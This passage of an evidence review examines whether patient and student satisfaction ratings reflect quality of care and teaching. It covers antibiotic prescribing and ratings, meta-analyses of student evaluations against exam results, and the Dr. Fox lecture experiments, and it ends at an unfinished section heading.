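*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 30 studies published up to 2023, is less encouraging about how informative ratings are. Seven studies found that better experience consistently went with better safety, six found no association, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. King and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They work for a charity that runs patient surveys, so they have some interest in a positive answer, but they report the mixed results plainly.

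Their review doesn't directly contradict Fenton's findings. All 30 studies concerned hospital and specialist care, and most of the safety measures were things like falls, complications or staff opinions of how safe their hospital was. Some of the associations probably arise because patients notice when something goes wrong. In one of the studies, by Kemp and colleagues, patients harmed in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, their nurses and their care overall. Such ratings contain information about safety, but they don't show that more courteous care would have prevented the harm.

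Many of the favourable findings come from comparing whole hospitals. Across 25 US hospitals that treated 6,467 heart attack patients between 2001 and 2006, satisfaction was positively correlated with 13 of 14 measures of the quality of heart attack care. Hospitals with higher satisfaction also had lower death rates, even after adjustment for how closely they followed treatment guidelines.

Results for surgery are similar but less consistent. Cardiovascular Business' *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates* describes research by Sacks and colleagues on older patients at 180 US hospitals. At hospitals with higher satisfaction, fewer surgical patients died within 30 days and fewer had minor complications, but major complications and readmissions were no less common. One possible explanation for the lower death rate is that staff at these hospitals noticed complications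 sooner and treated them more successfully.

Even the link between higher satisfaction and higher cost can reverse. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarises work by Tsai and colleagues, who found that Medicare paid $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals with higher satisfaction, mostly because patients needed less care afterwards and fewer returned to hospital.

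Abdalla, Pavlova and Groot (2023), in *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care*, studied 17 hospitals in Saudi Arabia over 13 quarters. Better patient experience was associated with fewer readmissions, shorter stays and fewer infections, with correlations between about −0.30 and −0.39. The correlation with deaths was not significant (−0.07). Once Abdalla and colleagues accounted for the year and for differences between hospitals, only length of stay and one type of infection were still clearly associated with experience. Even a correlation of −0.39 is modest. Picking the better-rated of two hospitals slightly improves a patient's chance of avoiding an infection, but the better-rated hospital will often be the one with more infections.

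### Why patients and hospitals can give opposite answers

Satisfied patients can be more likely to die than less satisfied ones, even when hospitals with higher average satisfaction have fewer deaths. Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of frail and robust patients. At both, frail patients get more attention and rate their care a point higher than robust patients do, but more of them die. Hospital A is better staffed than Hospital B, so both groups give higher ratings there and fewer of them die.

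| | Average rating | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, frail patients | 9.5 | 8% |
| Hospital A, robust patients | 8.5 | 2% |
| **Hospital A overall** | **9.0** | **5%** |
| Hospital B, frail patients | 8.5 | 12% |
| Hospital B, robust patients | 7.5 | 4% |
| **Hospital B overall** | **8.0** | **8%** |

A researcher who compares the two hospitals will find fewer deaths at the one with higher ratings. Another researcher who pools all the patients, regardless of hospital, will find that 4% of those with a rating of 7.5 died, compared with 7% at 8.5 and 8% at 9.5. Both calculations are correct. Frailty cancels out in the hospital comparison because both hospitals have the same mix of patients, but it has a larger effect than the difference in staffing when patients are pooled. The second researcher could fix this by adjusting for frailty, but only with an accurate measure of it, and Fenton's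 critics doubt that the survey provided one.

This may also be why some studies of individual patients had different results from Fenton's. *Mortality among patients with acute myocardial infarction* found that heart attack patients who felt their care had been patient-centred did slightly better afterwards, even after adjustment for the treatment they received. These patients had all just had a heart attack, so how ill they were probably varied less than in the general population.

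Comparing hospitals is also difficult because they treat different mixes of patients, and because money can raise both ratings and survival by paying for pleasant rooms and enough nurses. Researchers can partly avoid these problems when something close to chance, such as which ambulance company answers the call, decides where a patient goes.

The two kinds of correlation are also useful for different decisions. For someone choosing a hospital for an operation, the comparison between hospitals is relevant and mildly reassuring. It is little help to a doctor whose patient is asking for a scan they don't need. A hospital can have excellent ratings and survival because of its nurses, while its doctors gain a few points by agreeing to requests they should refuse. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to look at individual requests and at the ratings patients give when doctors turn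 them down.

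## Antibiotics, refused requests and patient ratings: records of practices and visits

Coughs and colds are useful for studying such refusals because viruses cause most respiratory infections, so doctors should usually refuse requests for antibiotics to treat them. Prescription records show what the doctor decided, so researchers can judge the decision without asking anyone's opinion of the doctor.

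The records don't show which antibiotic prescriptions were unnecessary. Bacteria cause some sore throats, ear infections and cases of sinusitis, so some of the prescriptions were appropriate. Rita Mangione-Smith, a paediatrician interviewed for WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*, estimated that doctors at one American video service prescribed antibiotics about twice as often as the number of bacterial infections would justify, which would make roughly half of those prescriptions unnecessary.

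### English general practices

The largest study, by Mark Ashworth and colleagues at King's College London (2015), covers nearly all of England. It compared antibiotic prescribing at 7,800 general practices with the practices' scores in a national survey that 982,999 patients answered. Practices that prescribed fewer antibiotics had lower scores, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between practices and their patients. Of 13 measures of prescribing, antibiotic volume was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction. A practice that prescribed 25% less than the national average could expect a score 0.5% to 1.0% lower, according to Pulse (2015), a magazine for family doctors.

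Ashworth's team calculated that a score only 1% lower would move a practice down 3 to 6 places out of 100 in the national ranking, because most practices have similar scores. In an example from Infection Control Today, a practice at the 50th centile falls to the 44th or 45th.

These figures are roughly what we would expect if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. An average practice that lost one point would then drop below another 6% or so of practices, while one at the 5th centile would drop below only another 1% or 2%, because few practices score lower. A ranking therefore exaggerates small differences most in the middle, where most practices are.

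Ashworth's data don't show whether the patients who went without antibiotics were the ones who gave lower scores. The prescribing figures also include antibiotics for other illnesses, such as urinary infections, which often need them. Access to appointments could also explain the link between prescribing and satisfaction. If a practice makes it easy to get an appointment, more people with colds will come in and some will leave with antibiotics, but patients will be happier with the practice because they can be seen easily. A later analysis of 5,889 English practices in 2017–18, summarised by Physician's Weekly, again linked higher satisfaction to more antibiotic prescribing, but it has the same weakness.

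### Video visits

Records of individual visits are more informative because they link each rating to what that patient received. Martinez and colleagues (2018) analysed 8,437 video visits for respiratory infections with 85 doctors at American Well, a US telemedicine company. Foster and colleagues (2019) did the same for 12,842 visits by children, whose parents gave the ratings. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the results. The table compares these results with those of Kambam and colleagues, who studied the service that trains its doctors to explain why an antibiotic won't help.

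| Share of visits with five stars | No prescription | Another drug | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, American Well | 72% | 86% | about 90% |
| Children | 80.8% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Adults, Included Health | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

Visits that ended with an antibiotic got the highest ratings each time, but prescribing another drug, such as a nasal spray or cough medicine, closed well over half of the gap between an antibiotic and no drug. Patients seem to care more about getting a drug than about whether it is an antibiotic. A doctor can therefore avoid most of the drop in ratings by treating the symptoms. This can still be harmful, since the other drugs in the children's study included oral steroids, which have side effects.

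At Included Health, visits with an antibiotic had 2.56 times the odds of a five-star rating, after adjustment for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other characteristics. Since nearly everyone there gives five stars, the difference in the share of five-star ratings is only four or five percentage points. The average rating works out at 4.83 stars without a prescription and 4.97 with an antibiotic. Even that difference might affect a doctor's popularity, because Martinez's team noted that patients choosing a doctor at American Well often distinguished between 4.7 and 4.9 stars. A doctor who refused only some patients would lose less, about 0.07 stars if they stopped prescribing antibiotics in half of their Included Health visits and prescribed nothing instead.

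Kambam and colleagues expected the training to shrink the gap, and it was smaller than at American Well. The service's doctors also prescribed antibiotics at lower rates than those published for telemedicine, almost 75% lower for upper respiratory infections and 50% lower for bronchitis. This is encouraging, but the study included no untrained doctors for comparison. It also left out illnesses such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. A doctor who wanted to prescribe one could record a cold as sinusitis, and the study would not count the visit.

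### Highly rated doctors

Martinez's team also compared doctors, some of whom prescribed antibiotics in 19% of visits and others in 90%. Differences between their patients are unlikely to explain this range. Doctors who prescribed more tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. According to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), a doctor had to prescribe antibiotics at least half the time to reach the top quarter for satisfaction, and almost all the doctors above the 90th percentile prescribed them in more than 75% of visits.

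Higher-rated doctors therefore tended to do worse on this one aspect of care. With a correlation of 0.41, a patient who picks the higher-rated of two doctors will get the heavier prescriber about 63% of the time (assuming both measures roughly follow a bell curve).

The children's study shows that doctors can also earn high ratings in ways other than prescribing antibiotics. Paediatricians' odds of prescribing an antibiotic were less than half those of other doctors, yet their odds of receiving five stars were 50% higher. Parents may trust a specialist who refuses, or paediatricians may be better at explaining why the child doesn't need the drug.

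Evidence is mixed on whether a longer conversation can make up for a refusal. In the children's study, longer visits went with better ratings only when the doctor didn't prescribe an antibiotic. Each extra six seconds raised the odds of five stars by about 3%, so about four more minutes would have matched the effect of an antibiotic. At Included Health, each extra minute raised the odds by 3%. At that rate, matching an antibiotic would take roughly another half hour, and visits lasted nine minutes on average. Neither study recorded how doctors used the time, and explaining a decision clearly probably helps more than spending the same time looking for the patient's pharmacy.

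### When doctors refuse a request

Most patients who leave without a prescription never asked for one, so the video studies can't show how much refusing a request lowers a doctor's ratings. Jerant, who also led the larger repeat of the study on satisfaction and death, measured this directly with colleagues (2018). I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes their method. They analysed 1,319 visits in which patients made 1,691 requests, and doctors agreed to 85% of them. Patients then answered six questions from the Clinician & Group survey. For each type of request, they compared patients whose doctor refused with patients whose doctor agreed, adjusting for characteristics including health, personality and worry about health.

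Patients whose doctor refused them a referral scored about 20 percentile points lower on satisfaction than patients who got one. The gap was about the same for new medicines other than painkillers and antibiotics, about 11 points for painkillers, and about 9 for laboratory tests. Refusing an antibiotic, a scan or another kind of test made no statistically significant difference.

Doctors refused only 250 requests of all seven types, so there were probably too few refused antibiotics to detect anything but a large effect. The result for antibiotics therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the video studies. The 20-point drops are also less dramatic than they look, because most patients give high scores and, as with the English practices, a slightly less favourable answer can move someone a long way down the ranking. Doctors also chose which requests to refuse. If they refused more often when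 a conversation was already going badly, some of the dissatisfaction came before the refusal.

Other studies suggest that a refusal matters mainly to patients who had hoped for the drug. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, 95% were satisfied with the consultation, and those who received an antibiotic were no more satisfied overall than those who didn't. Among patients who had hoped for one, however, the odds of being satisfied were 61% lower for those who left without it. *Veteran Satisfaction for Upper Respiratory-Tract Infection (URI) Visits* (Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that American veterans' satisfaction was related to whether they had expected an antibiotic, but not to whether they received one. But the veterans were recalling visits that could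 be many months old, and any who were irritated might have given lower ratings on the day.

Doctors in the cough study did little better than chance at telling which patients were dissatisfied. Their guesses matched the patients' own answers in 89% of cases, but guessing "satisfied" for a random 93% of patients would have matched almost as often. Doctors' impressions still seem to have affected treatment, since their odds of prescribing an antibiotic were about 12 times as high when they thought the patient wanted one. Some doctors may therefore be prescribing to avoid complaints they would never have received.

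### Trials of prescribing less

Trials give better evidence on how prescribing less affects satisfaction, because researchers decide which doctors or patients get which approach. The Dutch trial IMPAC3T tested two ways of reducing antibiotic prescriptions for coughs. One was a quick blood test for C-reactive protein, which helps distinguish serious infections from those that clear up by themselves. The other was training in how to explain the normal course of a cough and what an antibiotic can realistically do. Its protocol, *Improving management of patients with acute cough*, planned for 20 practices, 40 GPs and 400 patients. Each practice would get the test, the training, both or neither.

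Training roughly halved the share of patients who received an antibiotic. According to *'Experience talks'*, a later paper based on interviews with GPs from the trial, both the test and the training reduced prescribing without worsening patients' recovery or satisfaction.

This is good evidence that doctors can prescribe far less without a large drop in satisfaction, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. With 200 patients on each side and about 80% of them satisfied, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to eight percentage points. The real loss is probably smaller. If training meant that a quarter of patients no longer got an antibiotic, and each of them became 18 percentage points less likely to give the top rating (the gap at American Well), the share of top ratings would fall by only 4.5 points. The trial could easily have missed a fall of that size, which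 would still be enough to move a doctor down several places in a ranking.

Other trials tested delayed prescriptions, which patients fill only if they don't get better after a few days. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* summarises the effects on satisfaction. Two British studies found lower satisfaction with a delayed prescription, but only one difference was statistically significant. A study in New Zealand found slightly higher satisfaction, which could have been chance, and one in Spain found no significant difference. In another British study, patients who received an information booklet were slightly less satisfied, which could also have been chance.

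A trial described in an NEJM article fits particularly well with the claim that patients prefer needless treatment. It compared an immediate antibiotic prescription, a delayed one and none at all. Patients given the immediate prescription were significantly more likely to be very satisfied, even though their clinical outcomes were no better. Differences in temperament or illness are unlikely to explain this, since the patients hadn't chosen their own treatment.

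### Do doctors prescribe for the rating?

These studies show that patients often give doctors better ratings for prescribing an antibiotic, but none tests whether doctors prescribe more antibiotics when their ratings have greater consequences. Martinez told WHYY only that concern about scores "could be" influencing prescriptions.

Doctors may also prescribe antibiotics to save time. Video doctors often earn more by seeing more patients, and Martinez's team found that visits ending in an antibiotic were the shortest. Martinez suggested to Consumer Reports that explaining why a patient doesn't need the drug takes longer than prescribing it. In the children's study, visits with an antibiotic were on average only 8 seconds shorter than visits with no prescription, but that average includes many parents who never wanted an antibiotic. Persuading a parent who did want one could take minutes.

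Doctors may also prescribe because they are unsure of the diagnosis. On a video call they can't look into a child's ear or swab a throat, and missing a bacterial infection could be worse than giving an unnecessary drug. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared video visits by 27,686 children. Children received antibiotics in 37.2% of visits with commercial telemedicine companies and 28.9% of visits with primary care practices. Since both groups were on video, the lack of a physical examination can't by itself explain the difference. Doctors at the commercial companies may depend more on ratings, but they are also less likely to know the family or be able to see the child the next day.

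Doctors worry about patient satisfaction. Keller, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) interviewed participants in an 18-month programme to reduce unnecessary antibiotics at 522 American practices that offer telemedicine. Participants had training, handouts for patients and reports comparing their prescribing with that of others, but they still named patient satisfaction as one of the difficulties.

Martinez's team suggested excluding visits for respiratory infections from doctors' overall ratings. This would remove the reward for unnecessary antibiotics while still counting patients' opinions of all other visits. If a company did this for a randomly chosen half of its doctors, it would also find out how much of their prescribing was due to the ratings.

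## Student ratings and exam results: the meta-analyses

Prescribing antibiotics is only a small part of a doctor's job. Universities can compare ratings with a broader measure of performance, because many large introductory courses end with an exam that all students take, whoever taught them.

### The multisection design

A multisection study compares groups of students, called sections, that take the same university course, each with its own teacher. All sections follow the same outline and take the same final exam. Students rate their teacher before the exam, and researchers then calculate the correlation between the sections' average ratings and average exam marks. If students learn more from higher-rated teachers, sections with higher ratings should get higher marks.

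The common exam matters because teachers who set and mark their own exams can be generous, which might raise both marks and ratings. Using section averages also matters, because a student who is doing well may enjoy the course and praise the teacher even if the teacher is no better than those of other sections.

Laboratory experiments allow more control, but many people doubt how well their results apply outside the laboratory, according to Abrami, d'Apollonia and Rosenfield in *The Dimensionality of Student Ratings of Instruction*. Researchers on both sides of the debate have therefore generally treated multisection studies as the best test of student ratings.

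Ideally the university would assign students to sections at random, but this is rarely possible. If able students seek out popular teachers, those teachers' sections will do well in the exam however they are taught. Some studies reduce this problem by adjusting the marks for students' earlier grades or ability.

### From 0.43 to nearly zero

The most influential result comes from Peter Cohen's meta-analysis *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981), which pooled 41 studies of 68 courses. The average correlation with exam results was 0.43 for ratings of the teacher and 0.47 for ratings of the course. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers". In 1989 Feldman reviewed the same studies by particular qualities and found the highest correlation, 0.57, for preparation and organisation. Teaching guides repeated such figures for decades.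 Vanderbilt University, for example, in its advice calls the multisection studies the most solid evidence that ratings reflect learning, and gives a correlation of about 0.43.

Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching*, found a much weaker relationship. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.33 when every study counted equally, but only 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. Clayson also concluded that the more objectively researchers measure learning, the less likely learning is to be related to ratings.

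Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found serious faults in both Cohen's and Clayson's meta-analyses. Cohen had given a study of five sections as much weight as a study of 75. Clayson had entered Cohen's whole meta-analysis as if it were one study with 35 sections, which makes the figure of 0.13 unreliable. Uttl and colleagues then ran their own search and found 97 multisection studies in 51 articles.

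Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in sections' exam results that ratings account for. The last column shows how often the higher-rated of two teachers would have the section with the better exam average, assuming ratings and exam averages both roughly follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | Higher-rated teacher's section does better |
|---|---|---|---|
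| Cohen, ratings of the course | 0.47 | 22% | 66% |
| Cohen, ratings of the teacher | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Clayson, all studies equal | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Clayson, weighted by size | 0.13 | 2% | 54% |
| Uttl, weighted by size | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| Uttl, corrected for small studies | 0.12 | 1% | 54% |
| Uttl, corrected, only studies that adjust for ability | −0.06 | 0.4% | 48% |

The title of Uttl's paper also says that ratings and learning "are not related". This is slightly too strong, since the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure of 0.12 runs from 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero. The interval for the last row, −0.17 to 0.07, includes zero. That row relies on only 34 studies, but these are the better studies because they take some account of differences between students.

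### How small studies can produce a false average

Forty of the 97 studies had ten sections or fewer. With so few sections, chance alone can produce a large correlation, for example if one or two popular teachers happen to get strong students.

Suppose ratings are unrelated to learning, and researchers run 100 studies of ten sections each. About 50 will show a positive correlation, averaging 0.27, and about 50 a negative one, averaging −0.27. If journals publish them all, the average is zero, and the small samples don't bias it. But researchers may not submit negative results, or journals may reject them. If journals publish all 50 positive studies but only ten of the negative ones, the published average is 0.18.

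The same selection does much less damage when studies are large, because their results never stray far from zero.

| Sections in each study | Average positive or negative result | Published average if only one in five negative studies appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.42 | 0.28 |
| 10 | ±0.27 | 0.18 |
| 30 | ±0.15 | 0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | 0.05 |

Publishing only statistically significant results can have a still larger effect. A study of eight sections needs a correlation of about 0.71 to be significant, so every published study of that size would then report a correlation at least that strong.

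Researchers can look for this problem by plotting each study's correlation against its size. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly above and below the result of the large ones. In Uttl's data, too many small studies lie above that result. One study of eight calculus sections reported a correlation of 0.91, while the largest study, of 190 sections of a microeconomics course, found 0.04. Some small studies reported strongly negative correlations, as low as −0.94, so the selection was far from complete.

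To correct for the pattern, Uttl and colleagues estimated that 22 studies were missing from the sparse side of the plot and filled them in, which gave a correlation of 0.12. Projecting the trend to an infinitely large study also gave 0.12. Excluding studies with fewer than 30 sections gave 0.10.

The same methods, applied to Cohen's own data, lowered the correlation for ratings of the teacher only to 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation. The rest of the drop came from adding studies that Cohen didn't have, many of them newer and larger.

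These newer studies differ from the older ones in more than size. Of the 17 studies with at least 30 sections, seven have authors from business or economics departments, and their correlations average about −0.02 when weighted by size. The other ten average about 0.21, and nine of them appeared before 1981. Ratings may be a slightly better guide in some subjects than in others, or may have been a better guide in the past. Either would mean that part of the apparent small-study effect is a real difference between courses.

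### Who did the studies

Uttl and two colleagues suggested another explanation in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*. They went back to the 97 studies and checked whether any of the authors had an interest in the success of student ratings. Few articles declared one, so the team searched authors' CVs and other publications. Where an author had several interests, the team used the one it considered most serious.

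| Most serious interest found | Studies | Average correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for or owns an organisation that sells rating forms | 15 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Administrator responsible for evaluating staff | 24 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Works in a unit that evaluates teaching | 12 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Developed a rating form | 3 | 0.15 | 2% |
| None found | 43 | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The correlations also fell over time, from an average of 0.31 in studies published before 1981 to 0.06 in later ones.

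The difference between the top and bottom rows is striking, but the 15 studies in the top row come from only three researchers and their co-authors, and 12 of them had 13 sections or fewer. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because small studies by authors with no known interest found both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, while all 15 in the top row found positive ones. The three researchers may have been more willing to publish favorable results. They may also write better questionnaires because they design them for a living.

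The lower rows are harder to interpret. The classification counts heads of department as having an interest in defending ratings, though some probably distrust them. McKeachie, whom it counts as conflicted, chaired a psychology department and had helped develop a rating form, yet found correlations of 0.06 and −0.20 in the two largest of six studies. The classification also leaves out interests on the other side, since students rate lecturers and some lecturers would be glad to see ratings discredited.

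An author's interests are also correlated with date and subject. Nine of the ten large studies from outside business and economics had an author with one of these interests, compared with one of the seven from business and economics. There are too few large studies to tell how much of the difference is due to bias, subject or period.

Greenwald (1997) counted publications on whether ratings are valid and found that the number critical of them fell from 15 in 1976–1980 to 3 in 1981–1985. Researchers may have thought that Cohen had settled the matter. Or critical papers may have become harder to publish, which would have made the published record more one-sided.

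### The case for the defence

Some of the strongest defences of student ratings come from the IDEA Center, a non-profit that sells a rating system. Its staff have an interest in defending ratings, but their arguments deserve an answer.

Poor measurement can hide real relationships. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019) criticises a well-known study for giving no evidence that its exam or its French rating form was reliable. The criticism is fair for multisection studies too. Suppose individual students' marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the true differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 3. In sections of 25 students, chance differences in who enrols also make the average mark vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Half the variance between sections is then due to chance, and even a perfect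 rating of teachers would have a correlation of only 0.71 with exam results.

Correcting for this would raise a correlation from 0.12 to 0.17. Ratings contain luck as well, and Benton and Ryalls (2016) recommend collecting them from at least six to eight classes before judging a teacher. If half the variation in a single class's ratings were also luck, the correlation between a teacher's long-run rating and true effect on marks would be 0.24. That is still low, because ratings would explain about 6% of the variation in teachers' effects on marks. Both corrections together would also double a negative correlation, from −0.06 to −0.12.

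Teaching also varies less between sections of the same course than it does in general. The teachers share an outline, an exam and usually a textbook, so a brilliant teacher has limited room to stand out. Ratings might be better at identifying a lecturer who is never prepared or whose course is badly designed. Multisection studies can't rule this out, because there is no simple way to compare different courses without a common exam.

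Almost none of the studies assigned students to sections at random, and this weakness probably makes ratings look like a better measure of teaching than they are. Before any correction for small samples, the average correlation between ratings and exam results was 0.30 in studies that did not adjust for students' ability or earlier knowledge and 0.12 in those that did. This suggests that a good part of the relationship reflects which students ended up in which section. The bias could run the other way in some courses, for example if weak students choose a teacher who is both popular and good.

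Perhaps the best argument for student ratings is that exams miss much of what students gain from a course. A good teacher may persuade students to continue with the subject or help them to speak with confidence, and a multiple-choice exam would measure neither. Benton and Ryalls note that student ratings agree with ratings by colleagues, administrators and trained observers. They also cite a review of 31 studies in which students' and lecturers' views of what makes teaching effective correlated at 0.71 on average. This is evidence that students notice things that professionals value, such as clarity and organisation. However, a fluent lecture can impress colleagues too, and agreement about what good teaching looks like doesn't show that students learn more from it.

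Benton and Ryalls also cite research covering nearly 500,000 classes, in which teachers got higher ratings when students said they had been challenged and held to high standards. This is much weaker evidence than exam results, because the same students both rated the teachers and described the teaching. Students who answer generously on every question could produce the link, as with patients who report on their own health.

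Stephen Downes, writing on downes.ca, objected to Uttl's conclusion because failing to find a correlation is different from finding that there is none. This would be a serious objection if the estimate were very imprecise, but the confidence intervals exclude anything close to Cohen's 0.43, at least if the correction for small studies is right. Downes also complained that "learning" was undefined and might only mean test scores. It does mostly mean test scores, so we can infer little from the result about curiosity or confidence.

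More recent studies support Uttl's conclusion rather than the earlier figures. They include *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (2025), a meta-analysis of 89 studies, and *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, an observational study in veterinary education. The veterinary study also warns that using ratings to judge teachers may lead to lower expectations of students.

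### What a weak correlation means for a university

Suppose a lecturer's ratings are one standard deviation above average. Using the invented marks above and a correlation of 0.12, we would expect that lecturer's section to score about half a point above average on a 100-point exam. With Cohen's correlation, the difference would be nearly two points. A department will therefore learn very little from ratings about whose students do best in the exam, and if it dismisses its lowest-rated lecturers, it will lose many whose students do as well as anyone's.

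This makes ratings a weak measure of exam learning but not a harmful one, because the average correlation isn't well below zero. But in one study of 119 macroeconomics sections, the correlation was −0.26, so the higher-rated teachers' sections tended to do somewhat worse. An average near zero could therefore hide courses where ratings are a useful guide and others where they mislead.

Multisection studies can't show how rewarding teachers for high ratings affects their teaching. They also stop at the final exam, so they don't measure how well students do in follow-on courses, where a teacher who drilled them for the exam may look less effective.

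## Experiments on lecturers' manner and students' sense of learning

Multisection studies can show that ratings and exam results are weakly related, but not why, because teachers of parallel sections differ in many ways. In an experiment, researchers can vary the lecturer's manner alone. The most famous experiment on ratings didn't do this, and people have argued about it for half a century.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

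In 1970 a small group of American academics at a training conference listened to a lecture titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The speaker was an actor, whom the organisers introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had rewritten a popular article on game theory until it made no sense, adding made-up terms, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, and had coached the actor to deliver it engagingly. He talked for an hour and answered questions for half an hour. The researchers then showed a film of the lecture to two more groups.

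The Michael Fox lecture had three audiences, of 11, 11 and 33 people, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study. Everyone in the first audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said it was well organised (Significance's *PhDs couldn't tell an actor from a renowned scientist*). None of the 55 listeners realised that the lecture was nonsense, according to Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980).

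Naftulin's team concluded that Fox had seduced his listeners into an illusion of having learned something. The study can't support this, because the researchers neither tested listeners nor asked them whether they had learned anything, as Ware himself later acknowledged. It also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a real expert with the same manner would have received better ratings because of the content. A few comments suggest that some listeners did notice something was missing. One complained that Fox "left out relevant examples".

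The questionnaire also made it easy to be positive. Its questions included whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and whether he dwelt on the obvious. A listener who understood nothing could truthfully rate Fox well on both. This is a flaw in the study, but it is also partly why the study is relevant, since many student questionnaires include similar questions.

Armstrong suggests that people may think more highly of an expert they can't understand. In a small test, 32 management academics read passages from research papers and judged the research less competent when Armstrong had simplified the wording. Fox's obscurity may therefore have helped him, although students who have to pass an exam are probably less patient with it.

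### Varying manner and content separately

For a controlled experiment, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) later recorded the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and the actor gave each version once in a lively, humorous way and once flatly. Irrelevant stories and circular remarks filled the time left by the missing points. The researchers randomly divided three classes into groups, and each group watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item form and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The results cover 207 students.

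| Lecture | Average rating | Average test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Lively, 26 points | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively, 14 points | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively, 4 points | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat, 26 points | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat, 14 points | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat, 4 points | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor was lively, cutting nearly half the material made no statistically significant difference to the ratings, but students scored 1.6 points lower on the test. If a university rewarded ratings, a lively lecturer could save a lot of preparation by covering less.

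However, the lively manner also raised test scores, by 2.4 points on average. If each question had four possible answers, a student who knew nothing would average 6.5 by guessing. The scores would then imply that students knew about eight answers after the full lively lecture and four after the full flat one, so delivery alone would have doubled what they learned. Ware and Williams point out that a lively lecture may instead have made students try harder on the test.

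Across the six lectures, average ratings and average test scores correlated at 0.87, twice what Cohen found in real courses. The highest-rated lectures were mostly the ones that students learned most from, even though critics of student ratings often cite the Dr. Fox research. The correlation comes from only six averages, and the lectures differed far more than ordinary ones do, so real ratings are unlikely to be this accurate. But the experiment shows that a lecturer's manner can distort ratings without making them useless.

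The distortion often shrank when researchers made the setting more like a real course. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of 40 years of this research, describes an experiment in which Williams and Ware paid students for correct answers. With payment, the actor's manner had no effect on test scores, although students still rated the lively version well whatever its content. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal went further, using a real professor who lectured on the students' own subject and giving students a week with relevant reading before a second test. A lively manner raised ratings regardless of content in only one of their four groups.

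Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and split the ratings into five aspects of teaching. In the condition most like a classroom, where students had an incentive to learn, a lively manner raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and fuller content raised the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. Without an incentive, manner had more influence than content on all five ratings and on the test. Liveliness may therefore matter most to students who have little other reason to pay attention, which would also explain why it sometimes helps them learn. A university that averages all the questions into one score loses the distinction that motivated students made between manner and content.

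Strømsø's review also describes an experiment in which Meier and Feldhusen told some students that their ratings would count towards the lecturer's promotion and others that the lecturer would use them to improve. The ratings did not differ between the two groups. The review also cites a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 Dr. Fox experiments, which found that manner had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while content had the opposite pattern. The meta-analysis included the caution that few real lecturers are as lively or as dull as the ones in the experiments.

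### Whether the audience felt it had learned

Forty years after the original study, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the same film to Israeli university students and asked whether they had learned anything from it, which Naftulin's team had not asked. To test several explanations for the high ratings, they also dropped the introduction of Fox as a world expert, reworded the questions negatively and warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. Students still rated Fox favourably, but most said they had learned nothing from him.

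Accounts of this result differ. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that almost all the students said they had not learned. Strømsø, who looked at the detailed results, puts the share who felt they had learned something at about 30%. That is a lot for a lecture with no content, but most students enjoyed Fox without believing they had learned from him.

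This suggests that universities should ask students how much they learned, as well as whether the teacher was organised and interesting. Their answers would probably identify a lecturer who talks nonsense. They may not identify one who teaches real material badly, because students would then have to judge how much they learned, not just whether they learned anything.

### Fluent and halting versions of the same lecture

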